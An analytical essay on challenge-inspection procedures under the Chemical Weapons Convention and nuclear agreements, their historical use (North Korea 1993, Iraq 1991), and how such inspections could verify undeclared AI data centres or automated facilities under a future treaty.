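The requesting state proposes a perimeter around the site, which must run at least 10 metres outside any building and can't cut through an existing security fence. According to the US commentary, this prevents a state from forcing its way into a building by drawing the perimeter along the walls. The convention guarantees access within the perimeter, but inspectors have to negotiate which buildings they may enter.

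If the host objects to the requested perimeter, it can propose another that encloses all of the first. Under the convention, the new perimeter should stay close to the old one by meeting at least two of three tests: the area is not much larger, the distance between the two lines is short and even, or part of the first line is visible from the second. However, "should" is weaker than "shall", and the US government reads the text as letting the host draw its line wherever it wishes, as long as it encloses the requested area. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours, the host's line becomes final.

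A wider line cannot keep inspectors out, because the host must still give access to the originally requested area by hour 108. But it gives them more boundary to watch while they wait. For a single hall measuring 200 by 100 metres, the tightest permitted line is 680 metres long. If the host moves it 500 metres further out on every side, it becomes 4,680 metres long, almost seven times the length.

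The team may also use positioning equipment and local landmarks to check that the host has brought it to the right place.

### Watching the exits and taking samples

*Exit monitoring* means recording what leaves the site before the inspectors can go in. For the first 24 hours after notice, nobody has to record anything. For up to 24 hours after that, the host can either keep the records, using traffic logs, photographs or video, or let members of the inspection team do so. Asada considers records kept by the host "utterly meaningless" if the host wants to conceal a violation. This criticism is fair when a government is hiding its own site, but if a company is hiding a data centre from both its government and the inspectors, the local police would have good reason to keep honest records.

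Once the team reaches the perimeter, it can film the exits and inspect departing vehicles, within limits it negotiates with the host. It has no right to inspect people, departing private cars, or any arriving vehicle. American negotiators wanted such limits because the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches.

The team can also begin *environmental sampling*, taking swipes of surfaces or samples of soil, water or air to find traces of past activity. It has a right to do this in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. Inside the perimeter, it needs the host's agreement, and the host can insist that the analysis show only whether particular banned or controlled chemicals are present. At least two approved laboratories must analyse any samples sent off site for analysis.

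A delay of five days may be acceptable for chemical weapons, mainly because inspectors can take samples. An arms control expert quoted by Asada points out that traces of production are very hard to remove, and that modern equipment could detect them in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning. If so, access to the vessel matters more than a few days' delay, which would not give the owner enough time to remove the evidence.

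### Managed access

*Managed access* is negotiated access that lets the inspected side protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. The host must allow as much access as it can, but it may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment, stores and displays
- log off computers and switch off devices that show data
- let inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings, or rooms within a building
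- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

The host doesn't have to explain why something is secret, but it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it can lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

Choosing buildings at random works better when the violation is more widespread. Suppose a campus has 20 similar halls and the inspectors may enter five. If one hall contains a violation, they have a 25% chance of choosing it. If four do, their chance of choosing at least one is about 72%.

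In ordinary chemical inspections, the *General Rules of Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site let inspectors interview any employee, read the records they consider relevant, have photographs taken and ask staff to carry out particular operations. In a challenge inspection, according to the US commentary, inspectors need the host's agreement to do any of these, except at declared plants that already accept regular inspections.

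National law can restrict access further. The host must take its constitution into account, so the United States would not violate the convention if a court refused a warrant to search a private factory. Japan's law relies on fining owners who refuse to admit inspectors. Asada thinks this leaves more room for an inspection to fail than a system of warrants does. These legal limits would matter a great deal for data centres, because most of them belong to companies. A fine large enough to worry a small chemical firm could be trivial to the owner of a site worth several billion dollars.

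The inspection can last up to 84 hours, not counting briefings, unless the host agrees to extend it. The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base and a final one within 30 days of the end of the inspection. The final report gives the facts and describes how far the host cooperated, so every member state will read about a refusal to open a hall. The council then considers the report and any concern that the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. A state that abused this right may have to pay some of the costs. According to the US commentary, the council has no power to decide whether a violation occurred, and each state judges this for itself.

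### Applying the procedure to an automated site

The convention was written for chemicals, so applying it to automated facilities is reasoning by analogy. Its inspection procedure would probably work best for showing that a large undeclared data centre exists. A hall with 10,000 AI chips contains about 1,250 servers if each holds eight chips, along with cooling pipes, heavy cables and transformers for roughly 10 megawatts. Even if the owner removed every server within five days, much of the rest would still be there and would be hard to explain in a supposed warehouse. These fixtures are the nearest equivalent to chemical traces, though those in a robot factory would be less distinctive.

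Inspectors would find it much harder to establish whether the site had been running without people. An owner can change the software in minutes and bring in a full shift of workers within hours, and neither change would leave a trace that a swipe or an air sample could reveal. In the example, the owner would hear about the inspection on Monday morning and could have people at every desk by Tuesday. The inspectors would arrive at the gate on Wednesday, with no right to inspect anyone going in, and would see the control room on Saturday at the latest.

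Exit monitoring has a similar weakness because it covers vehicles, but the most valuable thing in a data centre may be a trained AI model, which can leave through a fibre-optic cable. Inspectors could ask the owner to preserve records of network traffic from the moment of notice, although the convention does not require the owner to do so.

The rules on secrets cause the greatest difficulty. Inspectors lose little when a computer is covered in most chemical plants, because it has little to do with the suspected violation, but in a data centre the computers are what they have come to examine. A host could use its ordinary rights to cover the cabinets and blank the control-room screens. It would still have to show by other means that the site obeyed the rules, but the inspectors would have lost the best evidence. An agreement on automated sites would therefore have to specify which computers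 and displays must stay on and visible.

### What inspectors would need to see

Inspectors checking a staffing rule would need different evidence, and each item would reveal something a lawful owner might reasonably want to protect.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The site in operation, day and night | how many people are there and what they do | layout, equipment and speed of production |
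| Control logs | whether commands come from people or software | production methods, customers, weak points in computer security |
| Payroll and door records | who came to work before the notice | names, wages and movements of staff |
| Interviews | whether staff know the site and have authority over it | trade secrets that employees happen to know |
| A trial without automation | whether people can stop the work or take it over | how the plant fails and how quickly it recovers |

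Records from before the notice are especially useful because they describe the site when its owner wasn't expecting visitors. Suppose an owner claims that 300 people work on site every day, but the door records show about 15 a day for the three months before notice and 290 on the day after. That increase would be strong evidence that the owner had staged the workforce. An owner could forge the door records, so inspectors should also compare the payroll with the government's records of tax or social insurance payments. This check would be less useful if that government were hiding the site.

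Inspectors can learn more from control logs by comparing them with the door records. For example, if a log lists 600 commands under operators' names in a month, but only 60 were issued when anyone was in the control room, the other 540 came either from people working elsewhere or from software using a person's account. Inspectors would have to find out which.

Owners could also edit the logs during the days before access. As a safeguard, the owner of a declared site could send the verifying body a *hash* of each day's log. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the log from it, but even a small later change to the log would produce a different hash. This method cannot detect a log that was false from the beginning, and it does not help with an undeclared facility, whose owner would not have sent any hashes.

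Under the convention's usual conditions, representatives of the host sit in on interviews and can object to questions, so an employee is unlikely to admit that the software makes all the decisions. Detailed questions about the past would still help, because someone who started work only days before the inspection would struggle to describe last month's breakdown.

A trial without automation would be the most direct test, but the staff would have to carry it out. The convention forbids inspectors to operate a plant. They can only ask the plant's representative to perform an operation, which the representative must do "to the extent possible". The nuclear agency's rules from the 1960s, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), likewise bar inspectors from running a facility or directing its staff. In a simple trial, inspectors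 would watch the operators switch one production line or one row of servers to manual control, stop it and start it again, and check whether the software carried out the operators' commands.

A successful trial would show that people can intervene, but not that they ever do so in normal work, since a crew could rehearse stopping a line in an afternoon. Failure would also need careful interpretation, because no crew could run a modern chip plant entirely by hand. Inspectors should therefore test only whether people can halt or redirect the work. Even a short stop can be expensive, because it may spoil half-finished chips or, at a power station, cut off customers. The inspectors would have to limit the trial to a small part of the plant, and the agreement should settle in advance who pays for the damage.

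Owners would worry most about the control logs. In a data centre, these might reveal which companies rent the machines and what kind of AI models they are training, which a rival state would value. The convention keeps citizens of the requesting and host states out of the inspection team. But the requesting state's observer can talk to its embassy throughout the inspection, so the host would want to limit what the observer sees. The host could give inspectors edited logs that contain only the time of each command, its general type, and whether a person or a program issued it. The inspectors could then choose a few entries at random and compare them with the originals on the owner's machines.

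The control room may also be away from the site. A challenge inspection covers one site with one perimeter, so inspectors who found that a data centre was run from another city would need a second request to inspect the control room. If the control room were in a country outside the agreement, they might never see it. The convention covers members' facilities in non-member countries and requires the member to take "all necessary measures" to obtain access, but Asada reads the text as excusing a state that can show it did so and failed.

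### How other inspection rights compare

Nuclear agreements offer other models, some with much shorter notice. In the table, *complementary access* is the IAEA's right under the additional protocol of 1997 to visit places outside its routine inspections. The IAEA also has an older right to carry out a *special inspection* when it cannot do its job with its normal information and access.

| Inspection right | Who starts it | Notice | Where inspectors may go |
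|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection | another state | 12 hours before arrival, up to 120 hours before access | any location, under managed access |
| IAEA complementary access | the agency | 24 hours, or 2 hours at a site it is already visiting | declared sites and related places; elsewhere, at first only to take samples |
| IAEA special inspection | the agency | no fixed period, but it consults the state first | additional places, with the state's agreement |
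| Test ban on-site inspection | another state | the state hears within 6 hours of the request, before the vote | an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, with buildings later |

Complementary access would suit a staffing breach at a declared site better than a challenge inspection. Inspectors on a routine visit to one hall could ask to see another hall's control room on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances, leaving the owner little time to assemble a convincing workforce. But the NPT Briefing Book also says that access takes place only during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, a serious drawback because inspectors would miss the night shift. The agency must also give its reasons in writing. If it has a question about a declaration, it must normally let the state answer before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

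The IAEA's right to inspect undeclared nuclear sites is broader in principle than in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that the IAEA can specify any location and must give at least 24 hours' notice. At a location with no link to the state's declarations, however, inspectors may at first take only environmental samples. They may look around and use radiation detectors if the samples don't resolve the question. The state can also offer a neighbouring location if it cannot provide access. These limits are sensible for nuclear work, since tiny particles of uranium or plutonium can remain for years, but an inspector would learn almost nothing about a suspected data centre from swipe samples alone.

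Special inspections are not restricted to sampling in this way, but they depend much more on the state's cooperation. The agency must consult the state and needs its agreement to visit additional places. If the state refuses, the agency's board can rule that access is essential and urgent, and can report the state to the UN Security Council if it still does not comply. The agency requested a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in North Korea, which denied inspectors access in 1993. The agency still learned a good deal from the refusal.

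The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would be the hardest to apply to a building. According to the treaty text published by CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing for it, at least 30 of the council's 51 members would have to vote for an inspection within 96 hours of the request, so 22 members could block it by abstaining or staying away. Under the chemical rule, abstentions and absences would help the inspection go ahead. A request must also rest on data from the treaty's sensor network or on technical information that a state has collected. A former employee's account would not be enough by itself, although it might be the best evidence available for an automated site.

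Inspectors looking for a nuclear test could search a wide area, but they would have to wait to enter most buildings. They must first send the council a progress report, which can come as late as 25 days after the council approves the inspection. The council then has 72 hours to end the inspection. Access to a building could begin as late as 32 days after the request (4 days for approval, 25 for the report and 3 for the council's decision), and even then the team would have to show that it was necessary. The host can also restrict access to zones of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total. A zone of the maximum size is 2,000 times the area of a building that could hold 10,000 advanced AI chips. The delay does less harm in the search for a nuclear test than in the search for an automated facility, because an underground explosion can leave aftershocks and radioactive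 gas for weeks.

An agreement on automated facilities could combine the Chemical Weapons Convention's right to inspect any location with the IAEA's right to visit declared sites on two hours' notice, and extend both to nights and weekends. It could also drop the 72 hours of perimeter talks, which would cut the longest wait at an undeclared site from 120 hours to 48. Many states would resist because they would lose time they now have to protect military secrets and obtain search warrants. Even 48 hours is enough time to change software or staff a control room, so the owner's duty to preserve logs, door records and network records would have to begin when notice is given, and deleting them would have to count as a violation in itself.

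## Why states have not used challenge inspections, and what could replace the request

Faster access helps only if a government requests an inspection. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) states that no member had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, and no request had become public by early December 2026.

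In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom put questions to Russia under a milder provision of the same Article IX, which lets members demand an explanation through the Executive Council. A statement by Ukraine (2026) links the request to findings that the opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with the toxin epibatidine in Russian custody, where he died in 2024. Russia replied after eight days, and France sent a further letter on 4 May, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). A challenge inspection would have required a specific site to inspect, and the five governments may not have had one.

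### Practising for a request that never comes

The OPCW keeps training for a challenge inspection. In the year to mid-2025, 11 staff took an introductory course, 16 people attended a workshop, and 13 inspectors went to Slovakia to practise reconnaissance and sampling with real toxic agents. Many member states are less prepared. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had given no information about which radio frequencies a team could use. Settling these details after a request could take hours when the inspectors have little time.

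*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) lists eight countries that had run their own trial inspections, including India, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. British officials concluded from theirs that inspectors can have some form of access to any building, however sensitive, which weakens secrecy as an excuse for refusing all access. But the trials used teams of about ten people, and the hosts had volunteered. In a scenario that Tucker's workshop discussed, a 700-acre chemical complex needed 30 inspectors, and the two airlines flying to the country could take only ten passengers per flight.

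### What holds governments back

In 2000 the United States publicly alleged that Iran, a member of the convention, was still making chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of chemical agent. Iran denied it, and the United States never requested an inspection. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that Tucker thought the United States may have been unwilling to reveal the intelligence behind the claim. A request can leave out such intelligence, but the choice of building can still give away a source, and a government that publicly accuses another will want to convince its allies, which may require sharing the intelligence with them.

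Another possible explanation is that American analysts didn't know where the alleged Iranian stock was. The alleged amount was larger than the 1,308 tonnes that Syria declared in 2013, but inspectors need a specific site to visit, and an estimate of a country's total tonnage doesn't identify one.

Governments also fear that an inspection will find nothing. Suppose a state is 90% sure that a site is in violation, and inspectors would find proof at half of all sites in violation. If they find none, the chance that the site is in violation falls only to about 82% (0.45 ÷ 0.55), but the accused government will still announce that inspectors have cleared it. Greengarden answers, correctly, that the convention sets no limit on repeat requests, but a second request would be harder to defend after the first inspection found nothing.

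The accused state may also retaliate with a request of its own. Greengarden suggests that several states could make the first request together, so that none of them is the obvious target, and expects the Executive Council to reject a baseless counter-request as frivolous. This seems too optimistic, because stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Greengarden argues that this threshold would let about eleven friendly members protect a request against Syria, but it would also let eleven members friendly to Syria protect a Syrian request.

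Some states have treated any request as an abuse of political power. John Bolton, then the American under secretary for arms control, rejected this view in January 2002 and called challenge inspections "a flexible and indispensable tool", but the United States did not go on to request one. Tucker warned that the longer states went without requesting an inspection, the more politically charged a first request would become and the more proof other states would expect.

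Members also disagree about whether they must consult before requesting an inspection. Under the convention, states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to settle their doubts by talking, without prejudice to their right to request an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust consultation first. The European Union reads the clause as encouragement, noting that the negotiators replaced an earlier "shall" with "should, whenever possible". The text better supports the EU's reading, but a government that skips consultation makes its request easier to criticize.

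*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari that Uppsala University published in June 2026, argues that states don't use challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. This fits Syria, which Russia protected. But no state has requested an inspection of a country without such an ally either, so the record can't show that the ally makes the difference. One ally can't stop an inspection on its own, but it can block later action, as Russia did in 2017 when it vetoed an extension of the UN inquiry that had blamed Syria for gas attacks. A government that expects no penalty to follow has little reason to take the other risks of requesting an inspection.

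Finally, governments have found substitutes for challenge inspections. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, mostly at the host country's invitation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* reports that Ukraine asked the OPCW to set up a new mechanism to investigate the allegations. Such missions can establish what happened at the site of an attack, but they are poorly suited to finding out what an uncooperative government keeps in a particular building.

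### The case for a request against Syria in 2018

On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons, 76 of them at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. Greengarden argues that the three states should have requested a challenge inspection instead. They could have specified the site, since they had already identified it as a target. Videos and witness accounts from earlier attacks would have supported the request without exposing secret sources.

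An inspection might also have settled a disagreement about Barzah. OPCW inspectors had visited the site twice in 2017 under a special decision of the council, and after the second visit they reported no listed chemicals in their samples and no suspicious activity. But Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first visit, partly because it postponed the date, and the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have given Syria only days of notice. If the three governments had filed a request on the morning of 8 April and Syria had kept to the convention's timetable, inspectors would have been inside by the evening of 13 April, hours before the missiles struck.

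It is less clear what they would have found. Chlorine has many lawful uses, and scientists at Barzah said they worked on medicines. Cylinders of chlorine there would have proved a violation only if inspectors could link them to the attacks. The strikes were also meant to punish an earlier attack, which no inspection could have done. Greengarden concedes that Syria might have refused to negotiate or open any site, and thinks this would have damaged the whole system of challenge inspections.

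Still, a request would have cost much less than an air strike, and the three governments could have attacked later if Syria had refused. Greengarden is persuasive on that narrower point. The argument also applies to automated facilities, since a state confident enough to bomb a data centre has enough evidence to request an inspection of it.

### Whether an unused right still deters

The convention's drafters meant challenge inspections to deter violations as well as find them, and Bolton described the inspections as a deterrent. On this view, the right to request an inspection can deter violations even if no state uses it, much as a tax office can discourage fraud at firms it never audits. Masterson disagrees, arguing in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* that because no state had ever requested an inspection, the Syrian government may have concluded that it could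 keep and use some chemical weapons without much risk.

The lack of requests fits both views. Nobody needs to invoke a right that prevents every violation, and nobody bothers to invoke one that has lost its force. But if deterrence were the whole explanation, governments would have had no serious suspicions to act on. They did have suspicions, about both Iran and Syria, and announced them publicly. What deters an owner is the chance that somebody will ask, and almost thirty years without a request give little reason to think that chance is high. (A tax office does audit some firms.)

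Evidence from a former violator could help to decide between the two views. Syria's new authorities added facilities to the country's declaration in June 2026, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, so the old government had chosen to keep some undeclared sites. Its files and former officials might reveal whether it had plans to empty those sites at short notice, or whether it worried only about air strikes. Plans to empty them would suggest that it took the threat of an inspection seriously. This evidence is one-sided, however, because a government that was deterred from starting a programme leaves no hidden sites behind. A first request would be another test. If other states then corrected their declarations or shut down suspicious plants, the earlier lack of requests had probably weakened deterrence.

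### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The IAEA itself requests special inspections, so no rival state has to make the accusation. It carried one out in Romania in 1992, after a new government invited it to examine plutonium work done under the previous one. North Korea refused the IAEA's request for a special inspection in 1993.

Samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, not just once in 1990 as it had declared. Waste at the two suspected sites might have shown how much it had separated. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, formally requested access to them. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. The agency's board backed Blix and gave North Korea a month to comply.

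On 12 March North Korea instead announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a process that takes three months. The board reported the country to the UN Security Council on 1 April. In May the council called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty, and China abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

The request did eventually lead to a deal in October 1994, when North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Access to the two sites was put off until much of the first reactor was complete. The deal collapsed before then, the special inspection never took place, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

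The agency had the legal right, physical evidence, satellite photographs and the support of its board, but it still did not get in. Twenty months passed between the request and the freeze, long enough for the owner of a hidden data centre to complete three six-month training runs.

### Inspections that no government has to request

Andersson Sundén and Leklem's group proposed a global network that would monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, and automatically trigger an inspection when readings were unusual. The proposal came out of a two-day workshop on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. With an automatic trigger, no government would have to accuse another or reveal a source, and nobody would be embarrassed if the inspection found nothing.

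The difficulty is deciding where to set the trigger. In the hypothetical country with 20,000 candidate sites, an image test alone would trigger about 204 inspections, while images and power readings together would trigger 13 or 14. Because a government hiding a site could withhold its grid records, a gap in the data would also have to count as an anomaly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers and the rules on access to later work. If a host refused an inspection, it would clearly breach a procedure it had accepted in advance and could not blame a hostile neighbour, but the inspectors would still not get in.

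A quota would make visits to undeclared places ordinary. The 1986 Stockholm agreement on military exercises in Europe is a precedent. Any member could demand to inspect an area of another's territory, but no country had to accept more than three inspections a year. American officers carried out the first one in the Soviet Union in 1987, and many others followed. States evidently do use a right of inspection when inspections are normal and limited in number, though looking for tanks in open country exposes fewer secrets than walking through a data centre.

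If inspectors chose 20 of the 20,000 candidate sites at random, they would have about a 0.5% chance of including one of the five undeclared facilities. They would use a quota better by mixing randomly chosen sites with sites chosen because of a tip. The host could not tell which was which, so a visit would reveal much less about the source of a tip. Under a quota, a host that admits inspectors to fourteen sites and refuses them entry to the fifteenth also draws attention to that site.

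Letting the verifying body's own staff start inspections would remove the need for an accuser. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) tells members that its secretariat cannot initiate any investigation and that only they can act. North Korea shows that a state can still refuse an inspection that staff have the power to start. A secretariat also depends on its members for money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW lacked a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid. An agency in that position might hesitate to send uninvited inspectors to its biggest contributor.

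### The clauses in a draft AI treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would let a challenge inspection start from either a state's request or the new agency's own analysis of intelligence, whistleblowers' reports and other information. The host would have to give access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could inspect any people or vehicles leaving the site. Both provisions are much stricter than the chemical weapons rules.

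The draft is weaker in other respects. A majority of a 15-member council must approve each inspection, so eight members could block one by voting against it or abstaining. Under the chemical rule, abstaining does not help block an inspection. The draft's voting rules do not exclude the suspected state, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council all have seats. The host must also approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved people, but the host could still refuse an inspection by objecting to the team, unless it loses its right to reject names once a request arrives.

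The draft caps inspections at 20 a year in each country unless the council changes the limit. In the invented example, 20 inspections would cover every site flagged by both images and power readings, but only a tenth of those flagged by images alone.

MIRI goes furthest on what happens after a violation. The council could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. If credible evidence showed that a state was working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, members could sabotage or destroy its hardware as a last resort. Refusing an inspection is a violation, but it is not among the listed grounds for using force. This limit is sensible because an innocent state may refuse an inspection to protect a military secret. Threats of force would also have little effect on nuclear powers, which include some of the states with the most AI chips.

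### Making refusal expensive

A refusal is itself evidence that a site is an undeclared facility. For a site flagged by images and power readings, the odds of this are 3.6 to 10. If hosts refuse inspectors at 60% of undeclared facilities and 5% of innocent sites, a refusal raises the probability from 26% to about 81%. These rates are invented, but a large gap between them is plausible if the rules give innocent hosts a good way to protect their secrets.

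At 81% the body still could not safely accuse the host of a violation, but it could justify a penalty for the refusal itself. The most practical penalty is probably to stop shipping AI chips to the country until inspectors get in. If the agreement made this automatic, it would need no Security Council vote or military action, and only a few chip makers would have to comply. The host would also be worse off the longer it delayed, which was not true of North Korea in 1993. The penalty would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips or on a hidden robot factory that buys its machines domestically, and chips already installed at the suspected site would keep running.

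## Iraq: sites missed before 1991, found in 1991 and wrongly alleged in 2003

Until 1991, international inspectors visited Iraq twice a year but missed a large nuclear weapons programme. Between 1991 and 2003, inspectors found most of the hidden sites, using powers that no ordinary treaty provides. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, partly because they wrongly believed that Iraq had revived the programme.

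### What inspectors saw at Tuwaitha

Iraq's main nuclear research centre was at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) lists what the agency inspected there before the war: two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. They took up little more than a quarter of the site.

The inspectors' job was to confirm that Iraq still had the nuclear material it had declared. Davis and Kay point out in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the rules covered declared material, not facilities, so a building without any was outside the inspectors' remit. The agency could have requested a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and there is no record that any government asked for one in Iraq or offered evidence to justify it. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work, but governments held what little firm information existed,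 and the agency's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence services.

From 1982 Iraqi physicists used other buildings at Tuwaitha to develop *electromagnetic isotope separation*, a way of enriching uranium. A separator turns a uranium compound into a beam of charged atoms and bends it with a strong magnet. The uranium-235 atoms, which a bomb needs, are lighter and follow a slightly tighter curve. With a curve radius of 1.2 metres, the two kinds of atom land about 15 millimetres apart after half a turn, and separate pockets catch them. Each machine produces very little, so a plant needs dozens of huge magnets and a lot of electricity.

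Iraq also cheated in the part of Tuwaitha that inspectors did visit. It extracted about 3 grams of plutonium from uranium fuel it had secretly irradiated in the inspected Soviet-built reactor, and another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from inspection. A bomb takes several kilograms, so the amount mattered little, but inspectors had missed an undeclared use of a declared facility as well as the undeclared facilities.

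### What satellites had photographed

In late 1987 Iraq began building a full-sized separation plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, according to *Nuclear*, part of the report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. CNS, an American research centre on weapons proliferation, puts the site at about 3.5 kilometres on each side. Iraq was also building a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat in the north.

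A site of that size was easy to see in satellite images, but analysts didn't know what it was for. During the Gulf War of early 1991, American planners thought it might make centrifuges or missiles. A pilot diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. This convinced the planners that the site was important, and bombers destroyed it, though the planners still didn't know what the equipment did.

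Al Furat, a plant south of Baghdad where Iraq planned to make centrifuges, was not hit in the bombing. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991) reported that the Pentagon had taken it for a general industrial plant. A United Nations inspection report later estimated that the plant could easily have made 600 centrifuges a year.

Tarmiya was hard to interpret. It had no air defences or rows of fences because the whole area around it was closed to the public, and its electricity arrived through an underground line. Most importantly, hardly anyone was looking for electromagnetic separation. The United States had abandoned the method in the 1940s in favour of cheaper ones, and experts considered it obsolete. Davis and Kay recall that even after inspectors began to uncover the evidence, some still found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied on it. Iraqi engineers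 had improved the old design with modern computer controls, and they didn't need it to be economical.

Export controls did not help either, because no government restricted the materials, machine tools and vacuum parts for the separators, which any research laboratory might buy. European foundries made rough iron castings for the magnets, and Iraqi workshops finished them. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes one foundry that received an order for 28 large iron pieces from another European company. Six had the same specifications as pieces the foundry had already made for Iraq's electricity authority. The size of the purchases might have revealed the programme, since a laboratory needs one or two such magnets and Iraq needed dozens. Davis and Kay leave open whether it should have made intelligence agencies suspicious.

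Thousands of people could also have revealed the programme. Davis and Kay cite an estimate of 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, while the Iraq Survey Group mentions only several thousand people. An early leak should have been likely, but the insider whose account exposed the separators fled only after the war. A verifying body should therefore not take a lack of informants as a sign that a site is legitimate.

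### How inspectors identified the separators in 1991

The inspections of 1991 followed Iraq's military defeat. On 3 April, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. The resolution required the IAEA to inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others that a new UN Special Commission chose. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) notes that the council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures. Trade sanctions were already in force. The teams had the right to enter any facility in Iraq and stop all traffic in and out of it, and governments now gave them intelligence about where to go.

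On 18 April Iraq declared that it had nothing to report. When the agency asked for clarification, Iraq listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim. The list left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Furat and the weapons laboratories, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a collection of extracts from UN reports.

The first team, of 35 people, worked in Iraq from 14 to 22 May. At Tuwaitha they found wrecked buildings stripped of equipment, and signs of burned records. Iraqi crews had brought in rubble from elsewhere to cover traces of earlier work. Iraq claimed that the Tarmiya site made electrical transformers, but the inspectors noticed that its power supply was far too large for that. A 175-megawatt substation fed the site, and a total of about 130 transformers of 1 megawatt each stood on the two sides of a hall measuring 80 by 120 metres. The transformers' combined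 capacity was almost 14 kilowatts per square metre of floor, nearly three times the figure for the 10-megawatt data centre described earlier.

This power supply was the first clue to what Tarmiya did, although wartime reconnaissance had already shown that the site mattered. During the same visit, a man fled Iraq and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha and taking them away. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, who had worked with such separators, studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya. Together, the plant's large power supply, the man's description of the process and the discs shaped like the separators' magnets made a strong case because each clue came from a different source.

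Inspectors had also taken swipe samples from equipment at Tuwaitha to check for traces of nuclear material, according to a United Nations report on the visit. Neither Thorne nor Davis and Kay say that the method was identified from these samples.

The second team was looking for the discs. On 23 June it reached a military camp at Abu Ghraib, where Iraqi officials refused to let it in. Inspectors photographed crates through the fence and heard heavy machinery moving inside. When Iraq admitted them three days later, the camp was empty. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992) reported that an American satellite had observed dozens of giant discs emerging from the sand while Iraq kept inspectors waiting.

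On 28 June the team arrived without notice at another camp, near Fallujah. Guards again refused entry but let some inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 lorries leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove around the camp, caught up with the convoy and photographed it, although Iraqi security men fired at them. The drivers had rushed to leave, and many loads were uncovered. The photographs proved that Iraq was hiding equipment and showed what it was. When the UN asked to see the convoy, Iraq assembled a different one, and inspectors spent two days documenting that the photographed items were not on it.

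Iraq cleared Abu Ghraib within three days, and the challenge inspection procedure for chemical weapons allows up to five days between notice and access. The servers in a data centre would be much easier to move than a complete magnet, which weighed more than 50 tonnes.

Iraq admitted on 7 July, under threat of further measures, that it had worked on several methods of enrichment. At Tarmiya, eight separators had been running when the bombing began and 17 more were being assembled, in a hall designed for 70. The eight had produced about 600 grams of uranium, only 4% of it uranium-235. Davis and Kay estimate that at full capacity the plant could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Iraq also admitted having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. On 18 July the agency's board found that Iraq had broken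 its safeguards agreement. An Australian delegate at an IAEA meeting called this the first such case in the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

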